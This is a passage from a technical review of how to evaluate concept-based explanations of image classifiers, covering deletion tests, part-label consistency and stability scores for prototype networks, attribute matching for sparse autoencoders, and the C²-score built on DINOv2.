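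*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) showed that checking whether an explanation gives the same class as the network is a lenient test. Kumar and Ahuja used a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, a set of pictures of everyday objects and animals. The network's last layer has a list of weights for each class, which forms a vector with a direction and a length. They treated the direction as a concept and the length as its importance, which explains that layer perfectly. They then replaced the importances with random numbers. The explanation still gave the same class as the network on 97.5% of images, presumably because an image matches the direction of its own class far better than any other.

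The other scores were badly wrong. Kumar and Ahuja compared the network's class probabilities $p_i$ with the explanation's probabilities $\hat p_i$ by averaging this quantity over the images:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. With random importances it was 0.86.

They also tested seven published concept methods, with five concepts per class, and concluded that none was faithful. A sparse autoencoder did best, with an error of 0.195 and 99.2% agreement on the class. CRAFT had 90.6% agreement but an error of 0.878. Some of CRAFT's error may come from the test, which multiplies each concept's amount by its importance and adds up the results. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which have no sign and are not meant to add up to a logit. The test also covers only a network's final layer.

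FLINT's interpreter would suit this kind of measurement better because it already returns a probability for each class. The result would be useful because FLINT's training rewards confident agreement on the winning class more than it rewards matching probabilities.

### Where the two networks disagree

Parekh and colleagues examined the images on which the interpreter disagreed with the classifier in QuickDraw, which had the lowest fidelity of their four main datasets. In many of these cases, the interpreter still ranked the classifier's prediction near the top. Across the dataset, that prediction was among the interpreter's top two classes on 94.7% of images, its top three on 96.9% and its top four on 98.2%. Such high rankings matter more when there are many classes, as in CIFAR-100 and CUB-200. The two networks agreed on only 85.2% and 80.0% of images in these datasets, but the classifier's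 prediction was among the interpreter's top five on about 97% in both. The researchers argue that the attributes may still help explain a prediction that the interpreter ranks near the top.

They were most concerned about images that the classifier gets right but whose correct class is not among the interpreter's top three. The interpreter then offers no explanation of a correct decision. These 141 images made up 0.7% of the QuickDraw test set, while disagreements of all kinds made up 9.2%.

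Three of the 141 were labelled as apples and looked nothing like apples. To check this impression, Parekh and colleagues calculated each drawing's projection depth, a measure of how central a point $x$ is within a set of points $X$:

$$D(x \mid X) = \left(1 + \sup_{p} \frac{|\langle p, x\rangle - \mathrm{med}(\langle p, X\rangle)|}{\mathrm{MAD}(\langle p, X\rangle)}\right)^{-1}$$

The formula finds the direction $p$ in which the drawing lies furthest from the median, relative to the typical distance from the median in that direction (MAD). If that ratio is 9, the depth is 0.1. All three drawings had a low depth among the 8,000 training apples, so they were outliers by this measure too. Unlike the interpreter, the classifier had somehow learned to recognise such drawings.

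Parekh and colleagues suggest that disagreement between the classifier and the interpreter could serve as a warning about the classifier's prediction, but they leave this to future work. Their figures are encouraging. The classifier's class fell outside the interpreter's top three on 3.1% of images. Images where this happened and the classifier was right made up only 0.7% of all images. If both figures describe the same network, the classifier was wrong on about three quarters of the images where the two disagreed in this way, compared with 14% of all images. But a warning based on this rule would catch only about one error in six, and it would miss cases where the two networks agree for different reasons.

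### Shuffling the attributes

Parekh and colleagues tested how much the interpreter relies on its attributes by shuffling the attribute values within each image and leaving the weights in place. The sleeve attribute might then receive the collar attribute's value. They did the same with the concepts of SENN, the self-explaining network whose coefficients vary from image to image. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, and the accuracy that remains.

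| Images | FLINT's interpreter, loss | FLINT's interpreter, remaining | SENN, loss | SENN, remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.6 | 10.7 | 0.5 | 97.9 |
| FashionMNIST | 76.6 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.4 | 9.6 | 17.5 | 60.3 |
| QuickDraw | 74.9 | 10.5 | 0.3 | 85.2 |

Each dataset has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. Shuffling reduced FLINT's interpreter to guessing, while SENN hardly suffered on MNIST and QuickDraw.

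SENN's prediction can stay the same when the concept activations are shuffled, because its coefficients also carry information about the image. Suppose that for a handwritten 7, two concepts have activations of 1 and 2. Their coefficients are 3 and 2 for the class Seven, and 1 and 0.5 for the class One. Seven scores 7 and One scores 2. Swapping the activations changes the scores to 8 and 2.5, so Seven still wins. The coefficients in effect already encode which digit it is, so an explanation that credits the prediction to a particular concept would be misleading.

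FLINT's weights are the same for every image, so the attributes are the interpreter's only source of information about the picture. If the interpreter predicted well, scrambling them was bound to ruin its predictions. The experiment is therefore much stronger as criticism of SENN than as support for FLINT. It also scrambles the attributes as a group, so it can't show that the sleeve attribute itself matters.

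Shuffling changes only the interpreter's input, so this test would not affect the classifier's accuracy. The interpreter may depend entirely on a sleeve attribute even if the classifier's final layers ignore the activations used to compute that attribute.

Because of this gap, Parekh and colleagues don't guarantee complete faithfulness. They still expect it to be high, since the attributes come from the classifier's hidden layers, and they note that researchers have not agreed on a definition of faithfulness for a pair of networks like this. Using the interpreter to make the decisions, as they propose, would remove the gap and give a smaller model.

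This remedy works, but it changes some of the decisions. On CIFAR-10, the interpreter is only half a percentage point less accurate than the classifier, but it gives a different answer on 6.8% of images. Someone who needs to explain decisions the original classifier has already made can't use this remedy.

### Deleting concepts in order of importance

A deletion test measures how a prediction changes as concepts are removed. The researcher sets the activation of the most important concept to zero, rebuilds the layer's activations from the remaining concepts and runs the rest of the network, then repeats this with the second most important concept also removed, and so on. Suppose the rest of the network simply adds up the concepts' contributions to a Pullover logit of 4, with 2.5 from long sleeves, 1 from a closed front and 0.5 from a ribbed hem. Deleting them in that order lowers the logit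 to 1.5, then 0.5, then 0, while the reverse order lowers it to 3.5, then 2.5, then 0. A steeper early drop means that the importance scores better identify the concepts the prediction depends on.

*FACE* (2025) summarizes such an accuracy curve as one number, the area above it. It also uses the opposite test, insertion, which starts with every concept set to zero and adds the most important ones first.

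Deletion scores can separate concept methods that have similar accuracy and insertion scores. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* compares four methods on a DenseNet-121 that recognises eye diseases in photographs of the retina. All four had an accuracy of at least 99% and an insertion score of 0.98. Their deletion scores ranged from 0.455 for ICE to 0.954 for the paper's own method, with CRAFT at 0.850.

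In FaCT, deletion acts directly on the prediction to be explained, because the autoencoder is part of the classifier. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared three measures of importance on the same dictionary, so that only the order of deletion differed:

- FaCT's own contributions, which add up to the logit
- saliency, the derivative of the logit with respect to a concept's activation
- Sobol indices, which CRAFT uses

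The evaluation used eight test images from each of 50 random ImageNet classes and measured the top logit and overall accuracy as concepts were deleted. Both fell fastest when concepts were deleted in the order given by FaCT's contributions. This held for a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, and the advantage was larger at earlier layers.

The competing methods were fairly weak. Saliency doesn't account for how active a concept is, so a barely active concept can rank high even though deleting it changes almost nothing. Sobol indices can give a high rank to a concept that counts against the class, in which case deleting it may raise the logit. The Sobol estimates were also less precise because of the reduced number of samples.

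Stronger alternatives include integrated gradients and the product of a concept's activation and its derivative. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) adapted the deletion test from pixels to concepts. It showed that at the layer just before the output, these two measures, among others, achieve the best possible score on this test and two related ones. FaCT's contributions also multiply activations by weights, so a comparison with these two measures at earlier layers would be more demanding.

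Deleting the few always-active concepts caused the sharpest drops, which occurred at the earliest layer tested in each network. These concepts probably represent the average activation. They are as necessary for predicting "beagle" as for predicting "school bus", so they don't explain why the network chose one over the other.

The researchers repeated the test at these layers without allowing the always-active concepts to be deleted. The sudden collapse disappeared, and FaCT's contributions still gave a steeper drop than saliency or Sobol indices. This result is better evidence about the concepts a person would want to read about. An explanation would be clearer if it listed the always-active concepts separately, with their combined share of the logit.

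### Activations the network never meets

Deleting a concept can produce activations that no photograph would. A network that has only ever processed cars with wheels may respond unpredictably to the activations of a car without them. The car logit might then fall because the activations are unfamiliar rather than because the network relies on wheels.

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests partly for this reason. They also object that nobody knows how to delete a concept properly. The usual method is to set its value to zero, but this may leave traces of the concept or disturb other concepts. For example, if a dictionary has one entry for wheels and another for the lower half of a car, deleting the wheel entry leaves some of the wheel in the other.

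The problem is most severe for FaCT's always-active concepts, because the later layers have never received activations without them. The repeated test avoids this extreme case, but deleting dozens of other concepts may also produce unfamiliar activations. Using one dictionary for all three measures doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a measure could score best by picking the concepts whose removal makes the activations most unfamiliar.

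Deleting pixels produces images that are unfamiliar to the model, and researchers have proposed several remedies. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes ROAR, a method that retrains the model on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. The ROAD researchers found that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. Their method fills in the missing pixels with estimates and does no retraining. Retraining is less suitable for concepts, because the retrained network may use different concepts from the original network, which is the one being explained.

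A simpler safeguard is to compare removing the top concepts with removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts that also support the prediction, as *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does. If unfamiliar activations alone caused the damage, removing random concepts should do about as much harm. The match is imperfect because a top concept usually accounts for more of the activations than a random one, so it would be better to match the total amount of activation removed as well.

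Researchers can also replace a concept's activation with a value from another image instead of zero. *Why Fake?* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect manipulated images, combining the concept activations of one image with the rest of another image's activations. The prediction followed the concepts in 87.34% of cases. The concept activations are realistic because they come from an actual image, although the combination may still be new to the network.

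Fel and colleagues used the distance to the nearest real activations to judge how plausible the reconstructions of different concept methods were. The same distance could be calculated after each deletion, but work on language models suggests that it is a poor guide to whether the result is misleading. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and that this is sometimes harmless and sometimes misleading.

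*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests whether distance can tell these cases apart. The researchers planted an artificial pathway in language models, so that an intervention could produce the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Distance measures were never much better than chance at picking out these cases, and on one task they were worse. Checking whether individual units were active outside their usual range worked much better when the pathway affected single units. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on such unusual activity, but in one experiment with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. These results don't establish that the problem is rare in image classifiers, but a similar check of individual units in FaCT's later layers looks feasible.

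The objection affects FaCT's explanations less than CRAFT's. FaCT's contributions add up to the logit on the original image, with nothing deleted, so they remain a correct account of that sum even if every deletion test is flawed. Kumar and Ahuja themselves say that a model with a built-in explanation needs no separate check of faithfulness. The deletion test is still useful because the contributions alone don't predict what would happen if a concept were missing.

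### A basketball game classified as volleyball

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used FaCT to examine a photograph of a basketball game that a DenseNet-121 version of the model misclassified as volleyball. Heat maps for the two classes did not explain the confusion. The researchers then divided both logits among the concepts in the network's last block and selected six concepts from the twelve largest contributors to each logit.

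| Concept | Volleyball | Basketball |
|---|---|---|
| A: ball | supports | supports |
| B: jerseys | supports | supports |
| C: person in a sports shirt | supports | supports |
| D: limbs | supports | supports |
| E: volleyball | supports | no contribution |
| F: basketball | no contribution | supports |

Both classes scored well because of concepts A to D, which the shared dictionary links to both logits. These concepts appear in both sports, and the images that most strongly activate the jersey concept include examples of each. A classifier that relied on these concepts alone could recognize a team sport but would have difficulty distinguishing between the two.

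Either concept E or a shared concept could have made the classifier choose Volleyball over Basketball, since a shared concept can contribute more to one class than to the other. The reported percentages are not directly comparable between classes because each is a share of the total positive contributions to that class's logit. If the positive contributions total 20 for Volleyball and 15 for Basketball, a jersey concept that supplies 10% of each adds 2 to one logit and 1.5 to the other. To explain the error, a reader would subtract each concept's Basketball contribution from its Volleyball contribution, including negative contributions, and look for the largest differences.

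Researchers could then test the resulting explanation by changing the concepts' activations. *Why Fake?* reports that adding or removing concepts corrected 99.8% of the misclassified images tested, though a strong enough change might overturn almost any prediction. For the basketball photograph, a researcher could set concept E to zero and see whether the classifier then predicts Basketball. Removing the same amount of activation from the shared concepts instead would show whether E has a special role or whether any change of that size would reverse such a close decision.

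## Checks against human part labels

Removing a concept can show that a prediction depends on it, but not what the concept detects. A researcher can find that out by comparing the concept's responses with labels of what each photograph contains. CUB-200, the bird dataset on which Parekh and colleagues tested FLINT, includes labels for the positions of 15 body parts, including the beak, the throat, the tail and each wing.

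*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) uses these labels to define two scores, consistency and stability, for part-prototype networks. These networks classify an image by comparing its patches with learned examples.

### Patches and prototypes

ProtoPNet, published in 2019, was the first part-prototype network. On CUB-200 it has ten learned examples, or prototypes, for each of the 200 kinds of bird. A convolutional network turns a photograph into a grid of vectors, and each prototype is a vector of the same length. ProtoPNet measures the similarity between the prototype $p_j$ and every vector $z$ in the grid, and the highest value is the prototype's activation:

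$$g_j(x) = \max_{z}\, \mathrm{Sim}(z, p_j)$$

A linear layer then turns the 2,000 activations into logits. A prototype gets a positive weight for its own class and negative weights for the others.

During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the most similar vector from a training photograph of the same class, so every prototype corresponds to a patch of a real picture. An explanation can then show a patch of the test bird beside a patch of a training bird and present them as similar. Each prototype is thus a class-specific concept with its own example image.

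An explanation that matches two image patches is misleading if one patch shows a head and the other a belly. Training doesn't rule this out, because the network compares vectors and has no information about body parts.

### From an activation to a body part

To score a prototype's consistency, Huang and colleagues do the following:

1. They take a test image of the prototype's class, enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the image and find the highest point.
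2. They draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around that point.
3. For each labelled part, they write 1 if it lies inside the box and 0 if it doesn't. This gives a list $o_j(x)$.
4. They repeat this for all test images of the class and average the lists.
5. They count the prototype as consistent if at least one part has an average of 0.8 or more.

The network's consistency score is the percentage of its $M$ prototypes that pass. With $I_c$ for the test images of the prototype's class,

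$$a_j = \frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x \in I_c} o_j(x), \qquad S_{con} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\{\max(a_j) \ge 0.8\}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The stability test adds random noise to each image, finds the prototype's box again and checks whether it contains exactly the same parts. A prototype's stability is the share of images on which the parts in the box stay the same, and the network's score is the average over all prototypes.

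Here is a made-up prototype with five test images and three labelled parts:

| Image | Beak | Eye | Wing | Parts in the box after noise | Same list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | beak, eye | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | eye | no |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | eye | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | beak, eye | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | eye | no |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | | 0.6 |

The eye reaches 0.8, so the prototype is consistent, even though it responded to a wing on one bird in five. Its stability is 0.6. Images 2 and 5 count equally in that score, although the box moved a few pixels in one and across the bird in the other.

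By this definition, a prototype that always responds to empty sky is perfectly stable, because its box contains no labelled parts before or after noise is added. A stability score therefore means little without the consistency score.

### Most prototypes failed

Huang and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on five convolutional networks. Only 15.1% to 31.6% of its prototypes were consistent, so at least two thirds failed with every network. Of two prototypes for the Yellow-billed Cuckoo, one responded to the head on nearly every image, with a highest average of 0.97, while the other responded to the wing, the belly or the feet, depending on the image. Pictures of the first prototype alone would have given a very favourable impression of the method.

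They then built an improved version with a penalty that keeps deep layers spatially aligned with early ones, so that a position in the grid still corresponds to the same place in the picture. It also lets each prototype contribute only to its own class. Consistency rose to between 56.5 and 72.0, and stability to between 63.5 and 72.1, depending on the network.

More recent results come from *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026). Its model reserves five channels for each class, and each channel acts as a prototype. At every position in the grid, a softmax makes the channels of all classes compete, so a patch that strongly supports one channel can't also strongly support another. The model keeps only the highest value of each channel and shows the user the patch where that value occurs. The table compares OPAL with six earlier part-prototype models on CUB-200.

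| Model | Year | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LucidPPN | 2025 | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 2026 | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| PIP-Net | 2023 | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| ProtoPool | 2022 | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 2019 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoTree | 2021 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPShare | 2021 | 9.9 | 58.8 |

OPAL comes second on both scores, but the table leaves out Huang and colleagues' improved model. The figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool match those that Huang and colleagues measured with the ResNet152 network. With the same network, their improved model scored 62.1 for consistency and 70.8 for stability, which would put OPAL third on consistency.

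The ranking also mixes different underlying networks, and ProtoPNet's consistency doubled from one network to another. The small gap between OPAL and PIP-Net therefore doesn't show which design is better. Carretero and colleagues point out that LucidPPN has a different advantage, because it is trained with part masks generated by another model and so learns to follow body parts before it is tested on them.

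Carretero and colleagues made a more informative comparison within OPAL by removing the competition between channels and replacing each channel's highest value with its average. Accuracy barely changed, from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1. Huang and colleagues had found that more accurate part-prototype networks generally had more consistent prototypes. The OPAL result shows that accuracy cannot replace a measure of consistency, since a model can lose a fifth of its consistent prototypes while its accuracy hardly changes.

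### One class at a time

The consistency score tests a prototype only on images of its own class. A prototype for a cuckoo's head could respond to the feet of every sparrow and still score 1. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a concept keeps its meaning when several classes share it. That question doesn't apply to OPAL, because no two of its classes share a prototype. Carretero and colleagues list this lack of sharing as a limitation, since features such as a wing pattern recur across species.

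Training can even discourage sharing. Huang and colleagues describe a ProtoPNet prototype that matches the wing of the Chipping Sparrow but must not respond to the almost identical wing of the Field Sparrow, because a response there would count against the correct class. Letting each prototype contribute only to its own class removed this pressure. With ResNet34, the average number of closely similar prototypes in other classes then rose from 3.9 to 8.5 per prototype. A single shared wing detector might have replaced many of these near-duplicates.

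ProtoTree, ProtoPShare and ProtoPool share prototypes between classes, and they have three of the four lowest consistency scores in the table. These scores aren't enough to show that sharing lowers consistency, because consistency is defined for prototypes that each belong to one class, and it is unclear which images to use for a prototype that belongs to several.

The same calculation could test a shared dictionary such as FLINT's or FaCT's if a researcher computed the averages separately for each class to which a concept is relevant and required the same part to reach the threshold in all of them. Pooling the images across classes would hide failures. If a concept responded to the head on 90 cuckoos and to the wing on 10 flickers, the pooled average for the head would be 0.9, although the concept's name would be wrong for every flicker.

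*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* reports that images of one class often receive quite different learned concepts. Some of this variation may be legitimate, because a bird photographed from behind has no visible breast. Part labels can help identify such cases. If the breast is visible in two photographs of the same species and a "spotted breast" concept responds to only one of them, either the birds differ or the detector has missed something. A person can compare the photographs to decide which.

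### The window, the threshold and the labels

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) used both scores in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* but criticised them because the window is fixed at 72 by 72 pixels, regardless of how much of the picture affects a given position in the grid. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the window covers about a tenth of the area. Around a small head, it can contain the beak, eye, crown, forehead and throat, so a prototype may pass without anyone knowing which of them it detects.

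The position of the window is uncertain too. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image assumes that each grid position corresponds to one place in the picture, but in most of the networks that earlier papers used, every position depends on the whole image. Carmichael and colleagues calculated exactly which pixels affect each position, chose networks in which this region is smaller, and placed the window accordingly. One of their networks had a consistency score of 69.5 with this placement and 44.1 with the usual one, although its prototypes were the same. A version of ResNet50 scored lower with the new placement, 47.9 against 53.5. A consistency score therefore depends partly on how researchers locate a response, and two models' scores are comparable only if they used the same method for both.

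Carmichael and colleagues also call the threshold of 0.8 arbitrary. A network whose prototypes all have a highest average of 0.79 scores 0, while one with half its prototypes at 0.8 and the rest at 0 scores 50. They would prefer to average the values without a threshold, which would give these networks 0.79 and 0.40. Most of the values they obtained in this way lay between 0.6 and 0.8, close enough to the threshold for small differences to decide whether a prototype passes.

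They changed the test in two ways. CUB-200 labels left and right wings, legs and eyes separately, and a good wing detector could get 0.5 for each wing if half the birds faced the other way, so they merged the left and right labels. They also ignored parts that aren't visible in an image. Both changes seem right, but they make the test more lenient, and the paper prints its results beside scores that Huang and colleagues calculated under the original rules.

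Their last objection is that CUB-200 labels only bird parts. Part-prototype networks also learn backgrounds and other objects that help identify a species, such as the ocean, tree branches or a human hand. A prototype that responds to the sea behind every gull might have a very steady meaning and still get a consistency of zero.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues similarly object in their work on FaCT that part labels can omit a concept that a classifier uses or split it between several parts. Their examples include a helmet and the blaze (white stripe) down the middle of a dog's face. This is one reason they developed the C²-score, which relies on an independent vision model instead of labels.

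These objections mostly concern low scores, which can come from a detector that doesn't respond to any clear concept or from a clear concept that nobody labelled. The score alone doesn't show which. But labels can still show that a concept's name is wrong. If an explanation calls a concept "beak", and the beak is visible but outside the detector's region in 40 out of 100 images, the name is unreliable no matter how convincing the other 60 look. The people who marked the beaks had not seen the detector's responses, so they could not have adjusted the labels to fit.

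### Attributes in photographs and edited copies

Labels can also describe a whole picture. CUB-200 lists 312 attributes, such as a striped belly or a yellow crown, and records which birds have them. Many species share attributes, so a test that uses them covers several classes at once.

Klotz and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders against these attributes and the 80 object categories of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They trained the autoencoders on image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, so the results describe those two models and not a classifier. They tried four types of autoencoder with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries. In most of the autoencoders, about 32 entries were active on each image, which is also the average number of attributes per bird.

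They first match entries to attributes. An entry counts as present on an image if its activation is above zero. Its $F_1$ score for an attribute combines precision, the share of the entry's images that have the attribute, with recall, the share of the attribute's images on which the entry is active:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

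Because an autoencoder can split one concept across several entries, Klotz and colleagues also match small groups of entries. Suppose the first four of ten images show a striped belly. Entry A is active on images 1, 2 and 3, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.75 and an $F_1$ of 0.86. Entry B is active on images 4 and 5. Together, A and B cover images 1 to 5, with a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an $F_1$ of 0.89. Because the score improves, the procedure keeps B. It stops when adding another entry doesn't raise the score or when the group reaches a set size, which was three in the main tests.

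An entry can match a label well just because the two often appear together in the data. If most birds with striped bellies belong to one species, an entry for that species' beak will match "striped belly" quite well. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect. For birds, they used an image generator to change one attribute, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one, while keeping the pose and background. For COCO, they removed one kind of object from the scene. After checking, they had 2,933 bird pairs covering 43 attributes and 2,534 scene pairs covering 79 object categories.

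Their second measure, TAPAScore, uses these pairs. It treats a concept as present if any of its matched entries is active and compares the picture before and after the edit:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

$\Delta_{add}$ is the average change for the attribute the edit adds, and $\Delta_{rem}$ is the average change for the one it removes. Suppose in 100 edits from plain to spotted, the "spotted" entries are active on 10 pictures before and 60 after, while the "plain" entries drop from 70 to 40. The changes are +0.5 and −0.3, so the score is 0.8. The maximum score is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, because the scene edits only remove things.

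The autoencoders recovered only part of the information in the image vectors. For every type, they matched the attributes much less closely than a simple linear classifier trained on the same vectors to recognise each attribute. Groups of entries always matched the attributes better than single entries did.

Matches and responses to edits often disagreed. On birds, the matches of one type of autoencoder kept improving up to 2,048 entries, while its response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Across all the bird autoencoders, better matches went with better responses to edits, but on COCO this relationship almost vanished for groups of entries and turned negative for single entries. A researcher who looked only at matches would have chosen some dictionaries whose entries track what usually appears with a concept rather than the concept itself.

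The older measures that failed to tell trained autoencoders from untrained ones include one that checks whether similar images stay close together. An untrained autoencoder even scored higher on this measure than the trained ones, so a dictionary can preserve the layout of the data very well without containing anything a person could name.

The edited pictures have flaws. Klotz and colleagues reviewed 2,504 edited scenes that had passed an automatic check and rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object remained. They didn't review every bird pair by hand, and they estimate the remaining error rate among those pairs at roughly 10% or less. An entry might also respond to traces left by the image generator, but this is less likely as a general explanation because they report that entries matched to unedited attributes stayed stable.

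### Overlap with regions of the picture

Attributes show that something is in a picture, but not where. Region masks add the location by marking the patches that an object covers. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) measured how well the active patches of a dictionary entry fit such regions. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, so their results, too, are not from a classifier.

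Their measure is intersection over union, the number of patches in both areas divided by the number in at least one. If a bench covers 20 patches and an entry is active on 25, of which 15 lie on the bench, the score is 15 / 30 = 0.5. In one of their examples, an entry for a park bench was also active on the grass, which lowers the score.

They then changed how the autoencoder learns. Before training, they grouped neighbouring patches that the model's attention layers link to one another. Extra loss terms reward an entry for covering a whole group and penalize it for responding to several. At layer 15, the average overlap rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and the autoencoder still explained more than 99% of the variance in the activations. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new terms reward compact regions and the test measures how well entries fit regions.

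The higher overlap is also weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because Liao and colleagues match each region in an image to whichever entry overlaps it most. One entry might fit the bench in the first photograph and a different entry the bench in the next, and both would score well. To test whether a single entry keeps its meaning, a researcher would choose the "bench" entry on one set of photographs and then measure its overlap with benches in another set.

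## Checks by an independent vision model

Part labels cover only the parts that annotators chose to mark. Researchers can check a concept without them by running the same photographs through a second network, trained separately from the classifier, and comparing its vectors for the regions that activate the concept. If a "helmet" concept activates on a cyclist's helmet in one photograph and a baseball player's helmet in a photograph from another class, the second network should produce similar vectors for the two regions.

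Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built their C²-score on this idea. Their second network is DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. Its vectors work well for matching points across pictures, such as the left ears of two cats.

### From regions to a score

The consistency of a concept $k$ takes three steps to compute:

1. DINOv2 turns each image $I$ into a coarse grid of vectors. Another network, LoftUp, enlarges the grid until every pixel has its own vector, $\mathcal{H}(I)_{ij}$.
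2. The concept's input attribution, scaled to add up to 1, gives each pixel a weight. The weighted average of the vectors describes what the concept responded to in that image:

$$\mathcal{E}^k(I) = \sum_{i,j} \mathcal{H}(I)_{ij}\, \mathrm{Attr}^{k,I}_{ij}$$

3. The concept's activations, scaled to add up to 1 over the images, give each image a weight $S^{k,I}$. The consistency is the weighted sum of the cosine similarities between all pairs of different images:

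$$\mathrm{Consistency}^k = \sum_{I \ne J} S^{k,I} S^{k,J} \cos\!\big(\mathcal{E}^k(I), \mathcal{E}^k(J)\big)$$

The LoftUp vector for a point on a broom was noticeably similar to the vectors for points in unrelated photographs, because all of LoftUp's vectors share a component. The researchers therefore subtracted the dataset's average vector from each vector. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

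Suppose a "wheel" concept is active on three images with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It responds to wheels in the first two and to a round window in the third. The sum counts each pair of images twice, once in each order.

| Pair | Product of weights | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 1 and 2 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| Images 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Images 2 and 3 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
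| Total | | | 0.322 |

If all three regions had matched perfectly, the consistency would have been only 0.62. The weights of all pairs add up to 1, but the consistency leaves out the pairs of an image with itself, whose weights total 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

The highest possible consistency is therefore $1 - \sum_I (S^{k,I})^2$. With equal weights, it is 0.8 for five images, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. A concept with 90% of its activation on a single image can't exceed 0.19, however well its regions match. A rare concept may get a low score just because it is rare. Dividing the score by the highest possible value would correct this, and the wheel concept would then score 0.322 / 0.62 = 0.52.

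The way Parchami-Araghi and colleagues select images limits the problem somewhat. For each concept, they use the 5% of activating test images on which it is strongest, with a minimum of ten images if that many activate it. They discard concepts active on fewer than five images, so the average leaves out the rarest concepts.

### The random baseline

Any two photographs of beagles produce fairly similar vectors in DINOv2, whichever parts of them a concept responds to. This would give an unfair advantage to methods such as CRAFT, whose concepts each belong to one class and are active only on its images. The C²-score therefore subtracts the consistency of a random concept, one with a random attribution map on every image, from the average over all $K$ concepts:

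$$C^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{Consistency}^k - \mathrm{Consistency}^{rand}$$

The random concept scored 0.0005 over all ImageNet test images and 0.4008 on average within single classes. Without the baseline subtraction, a class-specific concept that responded to random places would have scored higher than a shared concept with a consistency of 0.39. The baseline also varied between classes, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so calculating it separately for each class makes sense.

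### More consistent than single channels

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's concepts with the channels of the same B-cos networks, treating each channel as a concept. The table shows their C²-scores.

| Network | Images | Layer | Channels | FaCT's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Block 4 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | Block 3 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
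| ResNet-34 | CUB-200 | Block 3 of 4 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34 | CUB-200 | Block 4 of 4 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

FaCT's concepts score higher in every row. Randomly chosen examples also look plausible, because the helmet and muzzle concepts score high even though each appears in several classes.

FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than those of CRAFT and Concept Relevance Propagation, which the researchers ran on an ordinary ResNet-50. This comparison is harder to interpret because the methods differ in the network they explain and the attribution maps they produce. CRAFT makes its maps by enlarging a coarse grid, so they include more of the area around the concept. A CRAFT concept could respond to the same pattern as a FaCT concept and still score lower because its map is blurrier.

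Subtracting the baseline also leaves the methods on different scales. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so the 5% rule falls back on ten images for a CRAFT concept. The highest possible consistency is then 0.9, and subtracting the baseline of about 0.4 leaves a maximum C²-score of about 0.5. A widely shared concept can score close to 1. Dividing each concept's margin over the baseline by its largest possible margin would be fairer.

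The same baseline can be too low for FaCT. FaCT's dictionary is shared, but some of its concepts respond mainly to one or two classes. A concept that responded only to school buses, at a random place in each picture, would have a consistency of roughly 0.4 because all its images show school buses, and the score would subtract only 0.0005. It would do about as well as the average FaCT concept without responding to any particular part of a bus. Some of FaCT's lead over the channels may therefore come from its concepts being more selective about classes. A researcher could measure how much by keeping each concept's images and weights and replacing only its attribution maps with random ones.

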